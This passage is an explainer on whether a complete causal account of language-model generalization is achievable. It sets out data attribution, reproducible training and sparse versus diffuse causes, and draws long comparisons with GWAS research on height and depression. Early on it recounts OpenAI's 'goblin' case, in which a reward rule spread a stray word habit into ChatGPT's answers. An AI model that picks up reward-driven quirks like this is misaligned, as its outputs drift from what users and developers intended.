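# Whether a complete causal account of neural network generalization is achievable

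## What a complete causal account would have to contain

Generalization is how a trained machine-learning model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. A causal account of generalization identifies the documents in the training data, the choices in the model's design, and the chance events in the training run that made the model behave one way rather than another. Whether anyone can give a complete account for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depends a good deal on how many causes there are. The causes are sparse if a few of them produce most of the effect, and researchers can then hope to find and change them one at a time. They are diffuse if very many causes each contribute a little, and even a full list may then be of little use. Geneticists faced the same question about traits such as height, for which they expected to find a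 handful of genes but found thousands of tiny effects.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an inquiry. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, staff noticed that the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before. The "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblins. During training, a scoring rule meant to encourage the Nerdy style had given higher marks to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The pattern then spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting, and creature words turned up in the training data of a later model, GPT-5.5.

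The scoring rule may not be the only cause. OpenAI introduces the story with the remark that "model behavior is shaped by many small incentives", and the rule could only amplify a word that the model already produced now and then. The investigation does not establish where that first tendency came from.

A language model is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture specifies which operations the calculation uses, how many layers of them there are, and their order. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many thousands of steps. Each step runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next word or word fragment, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, and uses a huge general corpus. Fine-tuning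 is a later, shorter stage that uses chosen data. It often includes reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rewards some of the model's outputs over others, as the goblin reward did. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data.

### Causes and contrasts

On the philosopher James Woodward's account, X is a cause of Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an intervention. It must control X completely, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. It must affect Y only through X. It must not be caused by anything that affects Y other than through X, and it must leave Y's other causes unchanged. A falling barometer predicts a storm because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm.

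Like a barometer reading, the 66.7% figure is only a correlation. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games, which would lead to more mentions of goblins under any setting. OpenAI ruled out differences in the questions when it examined the scoring rule, because it compared outputs for the same task. That comparison shows what the rule favoured, but not what a model trained without the rule would have written. OpenAI later removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so a fall in goblin mentions afterwards could not by itself show how much each change had contributed.

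On this account, the size of X's effect on Y is the difference between the values Y would take under two settings of X, with background circumstances held fixed. The effect can depend on those circumstances. Suppose two documents in a corpus state the same obscure fact, and either is enough for the model to learn it. Deleting the first changes nothing while the second is present, but if the second has already been deleted, the first is the cause of the model's correct answer.

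A causal claim therefore needs two contrasts, one for the cause and one for the effect. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer gives the full form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) reports as "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". The reward is a good candidate for why the model wrote "goblin" rather than a plain sentence, but why it wrote "goblin" rather than "gremlin" may have more to do with how often each word occurs in the pretraining corpus. The cause needs a contrast too, because "without this document" can mean a corpus one document shorter or a corpus with some other document in its place, and there is no reason to expect the two to have the same effect.

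A complete causal account would also have to specify which model it is about, because training on the same data with a different seed gives a different model. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the effect of data as an effect on the whole distribution of outputs across training runs. They find training examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average. Data attribution estimates how adding or removing training examples would change a model's output. *MAGIC* (2025) criticizes standard methods for predicting only what a newly trained model would do on average over the randomness of training, which does not explain why a particular model gave a particular answer. To explain that, *MAGIC* holds the randomness fixed so that only the data can vary.

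### The account that already exists

The demand for a complete causal account is easy to meet if taken literally. Training is a computation, so anyone with enough hardware can rerun it from the code, the data and the seed and get the same model. Together, those three things contain every cause of the result.

Repeating a training run exactly takes some care, because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and then 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of pieces and combine them in an order that differs from one chip to another, so the same recipe gives slightly different weights on different machines. These differences grow during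 training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen, who showed that changing one bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. Using the same seed is also not enough by itself, because different makes of chip generate different random numbers from it.

Engineers have nonetheless solved the problem. Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023), in *Levanter*, released training software in which the same configuration always gives the same result, bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a record-and-replay method that Chen and colleagues used to reproduce seven deep-learning models exactly, one of them commercial. The most thorough case is *OPEN-1B* (2026), in which Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues published a language model with 1.61 billion weights, its whole pretraining corpus, its code and a checkpoint from every hundredth step. They force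 every sum into one fixed order on all hardware, compute each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, and make the order of the documents depend only on the seed and the corpus. Anyone can replay a single training step on an ordinary computer and check that every bit matches. The full run is too much for one such machine, so many auditors each check some of the steps.

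For Open-1B, then, a complete causal account exists and is free to download. Researchers can use it to learn what effect a document had by deleting the document and retraining the model. But each such question requires a training run, and there are far too many to test, because even 300 documents have about 10⁹⁰ possible subsets that could be deleted.

People want an account that is shorter than the training run itself. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that researchers understand those lines. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, all open to inspection, yet nobody feels that they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording think compactness is necessary for understanding, at least for humans so far.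 Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, a game with 255,168 possible courses. No short set of rules is known for Go, and any small set leaves out rules that still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to be more like Go, because most of the information in such a network comes from facts about the world that nobody can derive from anything simpler, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them.

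According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a network generalizes by exploiting regularities in its training data, and regularities allow a shorter description. A network that had only stored its data could not use it to handle new inputs. So some compression must be possible wherever a model generalizes. This does not establish how much, and a description a thousand times shorter than a large model's weights would still be far too long for anyone to read.

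### Listing, predicting and controlling

A person who asks for a causal account may want a list of the causes, the ability to predict what changing them would do, or control over the result. An account that provides one of these often does not provide the others.

The Open-1B release is as good a list as anyone could ask for, but it offers no quick way to predict the effect of deleting a thousand documents. People can also predict an effect without having such a list. Woodward and Kendler (2023) point out in *Polygene Risk Scores* that people knew aspirin relieves headaches long before anyone knew how. Astronomers can calculate how a heavier moon would affect the tides, even though they cannot change the moon's mass.

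Controlling a system doesn't require much knowledge of what causes its behavior. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a list of the draughts or a forecast of when someone will open a window. OpenAI found the source of the goblins only after it had begun training GPT-5.5, too late to keep them out of that model's weights. For Codex, its programming tool, the company added an instruction against them to the standing text that the model receives with each request, and writing such an instruction requires knowing only the symptom.

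Prediction here means saying what an intervention would do, which is harder than forecasting from a correlation. For example, a polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many variants, places in the genome where people's DNA differs. The best score for years of schooling accounts for 13% of the variation among people of similar ancestry. But Woodward and Kendler argue that most of the variants in such scores sit near causes on the chromosome rather than being causes themselves. They add that "the effect" of raising someone's score by a given amount has no definite meaning, because many different DNA changes would raise the score equally and would likely do different things.

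### Measuring how sparse the causes are

Suppose we have a list of causes, each with an effect w. One measure of sparseness is the share of the total effect that comes from the k largest causes, taking absolute values. Another is the effective number of causes, which is (sum of |w|)² divided by the sum of w². This equals n when there are n equal effects, and so 1 when there is a single cause.

If eight causes have effects of 8, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the effects add up to 20, and the largest accounts for 8/20, or 40%. The squares of the effects add up to 92, so the effective number of causes is 20²/92, or about 4.3. The table compares this list with two others that also add up to 20.

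| Effects | Share of the largest | Share of the top four | Causes needed for 90% | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 40% | 80% | 6 | 4.3 |
| Eight effects of 2.5 | 12.5% | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| One effect of 10 and a thousand of 0.01 | 50% | 50% | 801 | 4.0 |

The last row has the lowest effective number of the three, yet covering 90% of the effect takes 801 causes. Squaring makes large effects dominate the effective number, so it can obscure a long tail of small effects that add up to half the total. Reporting either measure alone can therefore mislead.

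Both measures also ignore sign, so two causes with effects of +8 and −7 have a total of 15, even though their joint effect is only 1. The measures also assume that causes are additive, meaning that their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. The two documents stating the same obscure fact violate this assumption, because deleting either one alone has no effect, while deleting both removes the answer.

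### How many large causes there can be

Simple algebra limits how many causes can each have a large effect on the same outcome. Let y be the outcome, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let U₁ to Uₚ be causes rescaled in the same way and uncorrelated with one another. Write rᵢ for the correlation between Uᵢ and y, which after the rescaling is just the average of their product. Now subtract from y the part that the causes predict, r₁U₁ + … + rₚUₚ, and work out the variance of what is left. The products of different causes average to zero, so the result is

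1 − 2(r₁² + … + rₚ²) + (r₁² + … + rₚ²) = 1 − (r₁² + … + rₚ²).

A variance cannot be negative, so the squared correlations sum to at most 1. If each correlation is at least τ in size, there can be at most 1/τ² causes. The limit is 100 causes when τ is 0.1 and 10,000 when τ is 0.01.

*The piranha problem* (Tosh, Greengard and colleagues, 2021) collects several results of this kind. The name comes from the folk belief that piranhas kept together in a tank will eat one another until few are left. The paper's target was social psychology, where a well-known 1996 experiment found that students walked 13% more slowly after unscrambling sentences with words about old age. The finding later failed to replicate, but the paper takes it at face value and supposes that 100 such influences act independently. Chance combinations of them would then routinely multiply or divide a person's walking speed by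 about 1.8, which is absurd. So there must be fewer such influences, or most must be weaker, or they must interfere with one another. The 2025 version, in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, adds the possibility that several of them are the same influence under different names.

That last possibility matters because the limit is looser when causes correlate. The squared correlations between the causes and the outcome sum to at most the largest eigenvalue of the causes' correlation matrix, which is 1 for uncorrelated causes and grows as they become more correlated. If 100 causes all correlate with one another at 0.25, the eigenvalue is 25.75, and each cause can correlate with the outcome at about 0.5. For nonlinear dependence, Tosh and colleagues show that the number of independent causes that each share at least α bits of information with an outcome cannot exceed the outcome's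 entropy (its total uncertainty in bits) divided by α. A yes-or-no behaviour has at most one bit of entropy, so at most 100 independent causes can each share 0.01 bits with it.

The uncorrelated case is easy to arrange for training data. A researcher could train a model many times, using a fresh random seed each time and tossing a coin to decide whether to include each document. The documents are then uncorrelated, so the limit applies directly. If the seed accounts for half the variation in some behaviour, the documents' squared correlations with that behaviour can sum to at most one half, so at most 50 documents could each have a correlation of 0.1.

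The limit doesn't restrict the number of small causes, and it covers only what varies. If every run uses the same architecture, the architecture correlates with nothing, although changing it might greatly change the model's behaviour. The limit also doesn't cover causes that work only in combination. If a behaviour appears when exactly one of two documents is in the corpus, each document is uncorrelated with the behaviour under the coin tosses, even though the pair determines it completely.

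Small causes also take many training runs to detect. The random error in an estimated correlation is roughly 1/√n after n runs, so a correlation of 0.1 is two standard errors from zero after about 400 runs, and a correlation of 0.01 only after about 40,000. A researcher can use the same runs to test every document, but with millions of documents, a great many would pass the two-standard-error threshold by chance. The researcher would therefore need a stricter threshold and even more runs.

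## What genetics found when it searched for the causes of complex traits

Height is a complex trait, meaning that many genes and many features of a person's surroundings affect it. Its inheritance puzzled researchers in the early twentieth century. Gregor Mendel's experiments had shown that organisms inherit discrete units, now called genes, and his pea plants were either tall or short, but human heights vary continuously, with most people near the middle.

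The statistician R. A. Fisher resolved the puzzle in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918). He supposed that many genes each add a little to a person's height, and that non-genetic factors account for the rest of the variation. If 100 places in the genome each come in a tall version and a short version, equally common, then a person's two copies of each place amount to 200 coin tosses. The number of tall versions averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. If genes give people's heights a standard deviation of 6 cm, each tall version must add about 0.85 cm. With 10,000 places, each adds about 0.085 cm. Both cases produce much the same bell curve, so nobody can tell from heights alone how many genes are involved.

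Fisher measured the spread of a trait by the average squared deviation from the mean. *A century of variance* (Charlesworth and Edwards, 2018) credits his paper with introducing the word "variance" for this quantity. The variances of independent causes add up, so Fisher could divide the variance of a trait among its causes. Heritability is the share of a trait's variance due to genetic differences. When geneticists say that something explains 5% of the variation in a trait, they mean 5% of the variance.

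Geneticists can estimate heritability by comparing relatives. Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If upbringing makes both kinds of twins equally alike, heritability is twice the difference between their correlations for a trait. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 would give 2 × 0.4, or 80%, which is about what twin studies find for height. *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS* points out that this method requires no knowledge of how many genes affect the trait or how large their effects are. Geneticists therefore had an estimate of the total genetic effect decades before they could list any of the causes.

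The assumption of very many tiny, additive effects became known as the infinitesimal model. Fisher adopted it mainly for statistical convenience, according to *A century after Fisher*, so a few genes could still have had most of the effect.

### The bet on a few genes

From the 1990s, many researchers studied a few candidate genes because measuring the whole genome was too expensive. They picked genes whose known biology suggested a connection with a disease, and compared people who carried different versions. In depression research the favourite was SLC6A4, which makes a protein that removes serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Common antidepressants block this protein. A stretch of DNA next to the gene, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version that laboratories could easily tell apart.

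Early studies linked the short version of 5-HTTLPR to depression, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. In 2003 Caspi and colleagues proposed that this was because the short version mattered mostly in people who had been through stressful events. Their paper has more than 8,000 citations. Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019) puts the number of studies on this variant at 450. They included a pooled analysis of 15 studies in which the variant predicted how well antidepressants worked, and a cost-effectiveness analysis that favoured testing patients before prescribing. By 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a role in depression, and *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that few groups agreed with one another.

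In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019), Border, Johnson and colleagues checked the 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten depression studies. They fixed their main analyses in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. For 16 of the genes, most earlier studies had focused on a single variant. Border, Johnson and colleagues tested these variants, alone and in combination with trauma or poverty, against eight measures of depression. One variant passed a lenient threshold on one measure, and each copy of it changed the severity score by less than 2%. None of the combinations passed. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were.

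Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. Border and colleagues tested this objection with simulations and found that, even with half of the diagnoses assigned at random, their samples would have revealed effects large enough for earlier studies to detect. The same data showed a strong effect of childhood abuse, which raised the odds of depression by a factor of about 1.66. The 5-HTTLPR variant made no detectable difference to that effect.

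The earlier studies had been far too small. Among 103 studies of candidate genes and environments published between 2000 and 2009, the median sample was 345 people. In a sample of that size, only a correlation above about 0.11 would stand out from random error, and a variant with that correlation explains more than 1% of the variation. Reliably detecting the strongest single variant then known for depression takes about 34,100 people. Most of the positive results must have been chance findings, and selective publication helped them accumulate. Of the first reports, 96% were positive, compared with 27% of attempts to repeat them.

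Depression is still heritable, and twin studies put its heritability at about 37%. Matthew Keller, the senior author, explained in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) that very many variants influence depression, each with a minuscule effect. Researchers kept using the candidate-gene approach after the result, however. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, assessed such studies and judged it unlikely that any single common variant would reliably show a large interaction with exercise.

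### How a genome-wide association study works

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests variants across the genome without guessing which ones matter. The first appeared in 2005, and *Twenty years of genome-wide association studies* (2025) dates the field's rapid growth to a large British study of 2007.

DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters. At most positions nearly everyone has the same letter, but at some, two letters are common. Researchers collect DNA from many people and use a chip to read several hundred thousand of these positions. Everyone inherits one set of chromosomes from each parent, so at each position a person has zero, one or two copies of a given letter. To study height, the researchers take one position, plot people's heights against their number of copies, and fit a straight line. Its slope is the estimated effect of one copy. They then repeat this for each of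 the other positions.

The calculation also adjusts for age, sex and ancestry. Ancestry matters because a variant may be more common in a region where people are taller because of their diet. The variant would then be correlated with height without affecting it.

Testing so many variants, like testing millions of documents, requires a strict threshold. A variant with no effect passes the two-standard-error threshold by chance about 5% of the time, so testing a million of them would give about 50,000 false hits. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants in the genome, and accept only results with a probability below 5 × 10⁻⁸ of arising by chance. An estimate must then be about 5.5 standard errors from zero, and the square of 5.5, about 30, determines how many people a study needs.

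Neighbouring variants are correlated because people inherit DNA in long stretches. When the body makes an egg or sperm cell, it assembles each chromosome from a few large pieces of the parent's two copies. Nearby variants can therefore stay together for hundreds of generations, and a person who has one usually has the other. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium. Suppose a variant affects height, and a neighbour with no effect has a correlation of 0.9 with it. The neighbour's squared correlation with height will be 81% (0.9²) of the causal variant's. In a large enough study, both variants will pass the threshold for statistical significance, as will dozens of others around them.

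This makes a GWAS affordable, because the chip can detect an unread causal variant by reading a neighbour. But it also means that a hit marks a region of the genome that probably contains a cause. To avoid counting one cause many times, researchers fit neighbouring variants together in one model and keep only those that still pass the threshold.

Even if researchers identified the causal variant, they would still have to find its mechanism. Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026) note in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* that most associated variants lie outside protein-coding DNA. Such a variant may change when or where a gene is active, and that gene may not be the nearest one. Hawkes and colleagues list this, small effects, and correlations between neighbouring variants among the reasons why the causal variants and genes behind most associations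 remain unidentified.

A GWAS also supplies the estimated effects that go into a polygenic score:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here β is the estimated effect of one copy of a variant, x is the number of copies a person has, and m is the number of variants. A person with two copies of a variant whose effect is 0.1 cm and one copy of a variant whose effect is −0.05 cm has a score of 0.15 cm. Researchers test a score on people outside the original study and report its squared correlation with the trait, which is the share of the trait's variation that the score explains.

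### The map of height

Height is easy to measure and highly heritable, so it became the test case. The first three GWAS of height covered more than 50,000 people and found 54 regions, which explained about 5% of the variation. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* calls this result very discouraging. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* reports that a 2010 study of more than 180,000 people raised the count to 180 variants, which explained about 10%.

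Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined 281 studies covering 5.4 million people. They found 12,111 independent hits, which explain about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. They also re-analysed older data and subsets of their own so that they could compare hits at different sample sizes on the same terms. In the table, a position counts as near a hit if it is within 35,000 DNA letters of one.

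| People, up to | Independent hits | Share of the genome near a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 242,000 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 696,000 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 1.6 million | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2.5 million | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4.1 million | 9,863 | 18.4% |
| 5.3 million (all ancestries) | 12,111 | about 21% |

The average hit explains about 0.0033% of the variation in height (40% divided by 12,111). Adult heights within one sex have a standard deviation of about 6.5 cm, so for a variant whose two versions are equally common, this share corresponds to about half a millimetre per copy. The smallest effect detectable in a study of 345 people explains about 350 times as much variation.

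The studies had to be so large because the average hit explains so little of the variation. With n people, the squared distance of a variant's estimated effect from zero, in standard errors, averages about n times the share of variation that the variant explains. For the average hit, whose share is 0.000033, reaching the threshold of 30 takes 30/0.000033, or about 900,000 people, and even then the variant has only about an even chance of passing. With 130,000 people, a variant must explain about 0.023% of the variation to have that chance, seven times as much as the average hit. With 5.3 million, it must explain less than 0.0006%.

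The variants differ in the size of their effects, whereas in the simplest version of Fisher's model they would all have the same effect. The 180 variants known in 2010 were about 1.5% of the later number, yet they explained roughly a quarter as much variation as all 12,111. The rest form a very long tail of smaller effects. When Yengo and colleagues increased their sample from 2.5 million to 4.1 million people of European ancestry, they found 2,843 more associations, but the accuracy of the polygenic score rose by less than 2.7 percentage points.

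New hits also tend to fall near old ones. Of the 12,111, 69% have another independent hit within 100,000 letters, and there are 25 near ACAN, a gene whose mutations can cause very short stature. Yengo and colleagues merged overlapping neighbourhoods around the hits, which left 7,209 regions. These contain essentially all of the heritability that common variants account for in people of European ancestry, while regions around randomly chosen but otherwise similar variants contain only about 27% of it. For common variants and height, the 7,209 regions cover only about a fifth of the genome, although some geneticists had expected a large enough study to implicate every part of it, a prediction related to the omnigenic model.

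### Missing heritability

In 2009, the genetic variants known to be associated with height explained about 5% of its variation, while studies of relatives put its heritability at about 80%. Geneticists called the difference "missing heritability". The known variants might have been only those with the largest effects among a great many, the genotyping chips might have been unable to detect the other causes, or the studies of relatives might have been wrong.

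A method published in 2010 narrowed down the possibilities by estimating the total effect of all the variants on a chip without identifying any of them. By chance, some pairs of strangers share slightly more DNA than others. If the pairs who share more are also slightly closer in height, the strength of that relationship gives the heritability due to the variants on the chip. For height it was about 45%, as Visscher recounts in *Common variants and their contribution to heritability*. So about 40 of the missing percentage points came from common variants whose effects were too small to pass the threshold, and Yengo and colleagues later found those variants.

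Rare variants were the obvious candidates to explain the remainder, because chips mostly miss them. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026; published online in November 2025) used complete genomes instead. They applied a version of the same method to 40 million variants, including some carried by only one chromosome in 10,000, in 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry from the UK Biobank, a large health study. For comparison, they estimated heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the UK Biobank.

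On average across 34 traits, the genomes accounted for 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points and rare variants (those with a frequency below 1%) contributed 20. The two estimates did not differ significantly for 15 traits, but they did for height, whose heritability was 71% when estimated from genomes and 88% when estimated from relatives. The figure for rare variants may be somewhat high, because Wainschtein and colleagues included only traits for which rare variants had a detectable effect. The remaining 12% could come from even rarer variants, large rearrangements of DNA that standard sequencing handles badly, or interactions between genes that inflate the estimates from relatives.

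Estimating total heritability still falls far short of listing the variants responsible for it. In the same data, the common variants identified individually together explained on average 31% of the common-variant heritability, and the rare ones explained 11% of the rare-variant heritability.

Geneticists also dispute whether the total was right. Twin studies put the heritability of a typical trait at 50–60%, but estimates from genomes averaged only 28% across the 34 traits. The geneticist Sasha Gusev argued in The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that the twin figures are about twice what they should be. His main evidence is that three methods with different weaknesses, used on people in Iceland, 23andMe customers and UK Biobank participants, all gave averages of around 30%. Two of the methods compare people within families, so differences in upbringing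 between families cannot bias the results. On this view, little heritability was ever missing, and twin studies had counted some effects of shared environments as genetic.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* sets out the opposing case. The new study tested whether rare variants could close the gap between heritability estimates based on relatives and those based on genomes, and they mostly did. Its absolute figures may be too low for other reasons. For example, the UK Biobank used a short intelligence test with a reliability of 0.61, and correcting for this raises the heritability of the test score from 33% to about 55%. The post nevertheless concludes that neither side has won. A noisy intelligence test cannot explain why the estimates are also low for white blood cell counts. Twin studies might mislead because people choose partners similar to themselves,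 but this is also unlikely to affect blood counts.

Gusev's averages also have a weakness, because the three studies covered mostly different traits. Several methods did cover body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, but comparisons of siblings gave 39–55%, while the other two methods gave 29–34%. Gusev himself takes this difference as a sign of interactions.

Both sides accept that the genetic effects on these traits are spread over thousands of variants. They disagree about how much those effects add up to, which matters less for the question of how many causes there are. If Gusev is right, the existing lists of variants are closer to complete than they appear from the twin figures.

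To locate the rare causes, Hawkes and colleagues searched the whole genomes of 447,461 people in the UK Biobank and checked the results in 225,515 people from an American study. Of 75 rare or fairly rare variants that affected height in both, 97% were within 100,000 DNA letters of one of the 12,111 common variants linked to height. Regions that close to a common variant cover about 44% of the genome, so chance alone would produce much less overlap. Variants with a frequency below 1% accounted for about 11% of the heritability of height and almost none of the heritability of body mass index. Wainschtein and colleagues had found a larger contribution from rare variants to body mass index in largely the same data, so the exact split between common and rare variants is still uncertain.

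One of the rare variants adds about 3.8 cm to height per copy, about 70 times as much as the half-millimetre variant. But only about one person in 3,600 carries it, so it explains roughly 0.01% of the variation in height across the population. A cause can therefore have a large effect on the people who have it and still explain almost none of the differences between people in general.

### Listing, predicting and controlling height

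The list of common variants that affect height is nearly complete for people of European ancestry. It is much shorter for others. A GWAS of 294,000 people of mainly African ancestry found 453 associations. Even the European list consists largely of markers, each showing that a cause lies nearby in the genome.

Height can be predicted well without identifying its causes. A polygenic score that uses about 1.1 million variants, including those below the significance threshold, explains 45% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but much less in other populations. The average of the parents' heights explains about as much, and the two together explain about 55%. The prediction error has a standard deviation of about 4.8 cm with the score alone, compared with 6.5 cm with no predictor.

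Comparisons between siblings show that the score reflects more than family background. Chance determines which of a parent's two copies of each stretch of DNA a child inherits, much as coin tosses determine which documents to include in an imagined training experiment. Scores built from the hits alone explain about 33% of the variation in height between siblings. This is good evidence that DNA differences near the hits affect height, but it doesn't identify which DNA letter to change to alter height.

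The list offers little control over height. If each copy of a variant adds half a millimetre, adding 5 cm would take about a hundred changes to a person's DNA. The changes would have to be made at the causal variants, most of which are unidentified, and some would affect other traits too. About 8% of the variants that Wainschtein and colleagues identified were associated with at least two of the 34 traits, and one was associated with 14.

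Yengo and colleagues describe finding the responsible genes and their mechanisms as "a key bottleneck". Rare variants with large effects may help identify these genes. Seven common variants near the gene FGF18 each change height by less than 3 mm, too little to make clear which gene is responsible. Hawkes and colleagues found rare variants at the start of FGF18 with effects of up to 6.7 cm, and concluded that the common variants probably also act through FGF18.

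## Why genetic effects are spread so thinly, and whether the reasons apply to networks

Thousands of genetic differences each have a small effect on height. This is a reason to expect a language model's behaviour to have many small causes only if whatever spreads the effects so thinly in people also operates in neural networks. Geneticists have proposed three explanations, which could all be true: genes regulate one another through dense networks, natural selection removes variants with large effects, and many traits are combinations of simpler traits.

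### Dense regulation

Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) pointed out in *An expanded view of complex traits* that the variants affecting a disease are mostly spread across the genome, whereas they ought to cluster near the genes for some particular biological machinery if faults in that machinery caused the disease. They cite an estimate that at least 71% of the million-letter stretches of the genome contribute to the heritability of schizophrenia. When they sorted genes by function for three diseases, each category contributed roughly in proportion to its size. The largest contributor was the largest category, genes whose proteins bind to other proteins.

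Location did matter in one respect, because every cell contains the whole genome but uses only some of its genes. Variants near genes that are inactive in the relevant tissue contributed little or nothing. Genes especially active in the brain, the relevant tissue for schizophrenia, each contributed more than genes active throughout the body, but the second group is so much larger that it contributed more in total.

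Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to explain this. In this model, a modest number of core genes affect the trait directly. All the other genes active in the same cells are peripheral, and affect the trait only by changing what the core genes do. Because genes regulate one another, almost any active gene is probably only a few regulatory steps from a core gene. A variant that slightly alters a peripheral gene therefore slightly alters the trait. Peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so together they can contribute more to the trait than the core genes do.

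Suppose a trait depends on a single core gene, and variants near that gene produce a standard deviation of 1 in the trait. Variants near each of 100 peripheral genes produce a standard deviation of 0.2. The core gene contributes a variance of 1² = 1, and the peripheral genes together contribute 100 × 0.2² = 4. That is 80% of the genetic variance, although each peripheral gene contributes only 0.8%. If the standard deviation for each peripheral gene were 0.1, together they would contribute as much variance as the core gene, and at 0.05 they would contribute a quarter as much.

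Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, gave the model a mathematical form. They estimate that about 70% of the genetic variation in a typical gene's activity comes from distant variants, nearly all of them too weak to detect individually. If a trait's core genes vary independently, distant variants should also account for about 70% of its heritability. The share rises towards 100% if the core genes tend to push the trait up or down together. Suppose there are ten core genes like the one above, and each of the 100 peripheral genes affects all ten. If the effects have random signs, they partly cancel, and the peripheral share stays at about 80%. If they all have the same sign, each peripheral gene moves the trait by 10 × 0.2 = 2 and contributes a variance of 4. Together the peripheral genes then contribute 400, compared with 10 from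 variants next to the core genes, so their share is about 98%.

A peripheral gene that shifts the activity of many core genes in the same direction can also have a noticeable effect by itself. For example, one variant near the gene KLF14 is associated with type 2 diabetes and with the activity of 385 other genes in fat tissue.

The omnigenic model is hard to test because researchers seldom know a trait's core genes in advance. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues, 2021) therefore studied three substances in the blood with well-understood biology: urate, a waste product that causes gout when it builds up; IGF-1, a protein involved in growth; and testosterone. Earlier work had identified ten genes that help move urate between blood and urine in the kidneys. In a GWAS of 318,526 people, eight of the ten were near a hit,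 and six of the ten strongest hits were near one of these genes. Similarly, ten of the 14 genes in the pathway by which the liver releases IGF-1 were near a hit.

Yet these genes explained only a small part of the variation. The core pathways accounted for between 1% and 11% of the heritability that the measured variants capture, except for the region around one urate transporter, SLC2A9, which accounted for 20%. The rest came from variants scattered across the genome. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues conservatively estimate that there are 4,000 to 12,000 of these per trait, and the same method gives about 80,000 for height.

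The study supports the claims that core genes exist and that they explain little of the variation. It did not test whether the other variants act by regulating core genes, because nobody has enough data on gene regulation in the relevant cells. The strongest version of the omnigenic model, in which every active gene matters, may be overstated. Boyle and colleagues had estimated that most stretches of 100,000 letters of DNA contain variants that affect height, but the later height map did not support this estimate. They also acknowledge that some diseases may have no core genes.

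The shared weights of language models closely resemble dense regulation. A model uses most of the same weights to process a recipe and a legal question, so training on recipes also changes how it handles law. Each layer adds its results to a running set of numbers that later layers use, which leaves few steps between any part of the model and its output. A training document can therefore affect behaviour that has no obvious connection with its subject. The resemblance is weaker, but still present, in some large models that use only a fraction of their weights for each word fragment.

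Dense connections make it likely that most documents have some effect, but they don't determine how large the effects are. In the example above, the peripheral genes dominate if their effects are 0.2 but not if they are 0.05, although the connections are the same. For most behaviours, a corpus contains far more than 100 unrelated documents for every related one, which makes the unrelated ones more likely to dominate. But later training may overwrite the small changes they make. Networks may also have counterparts to KLF14, such as a reward that applies throughout fine-tuning and pushes the model in the same direction at step after step, as the goblin reward did.

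### Selection against large effects

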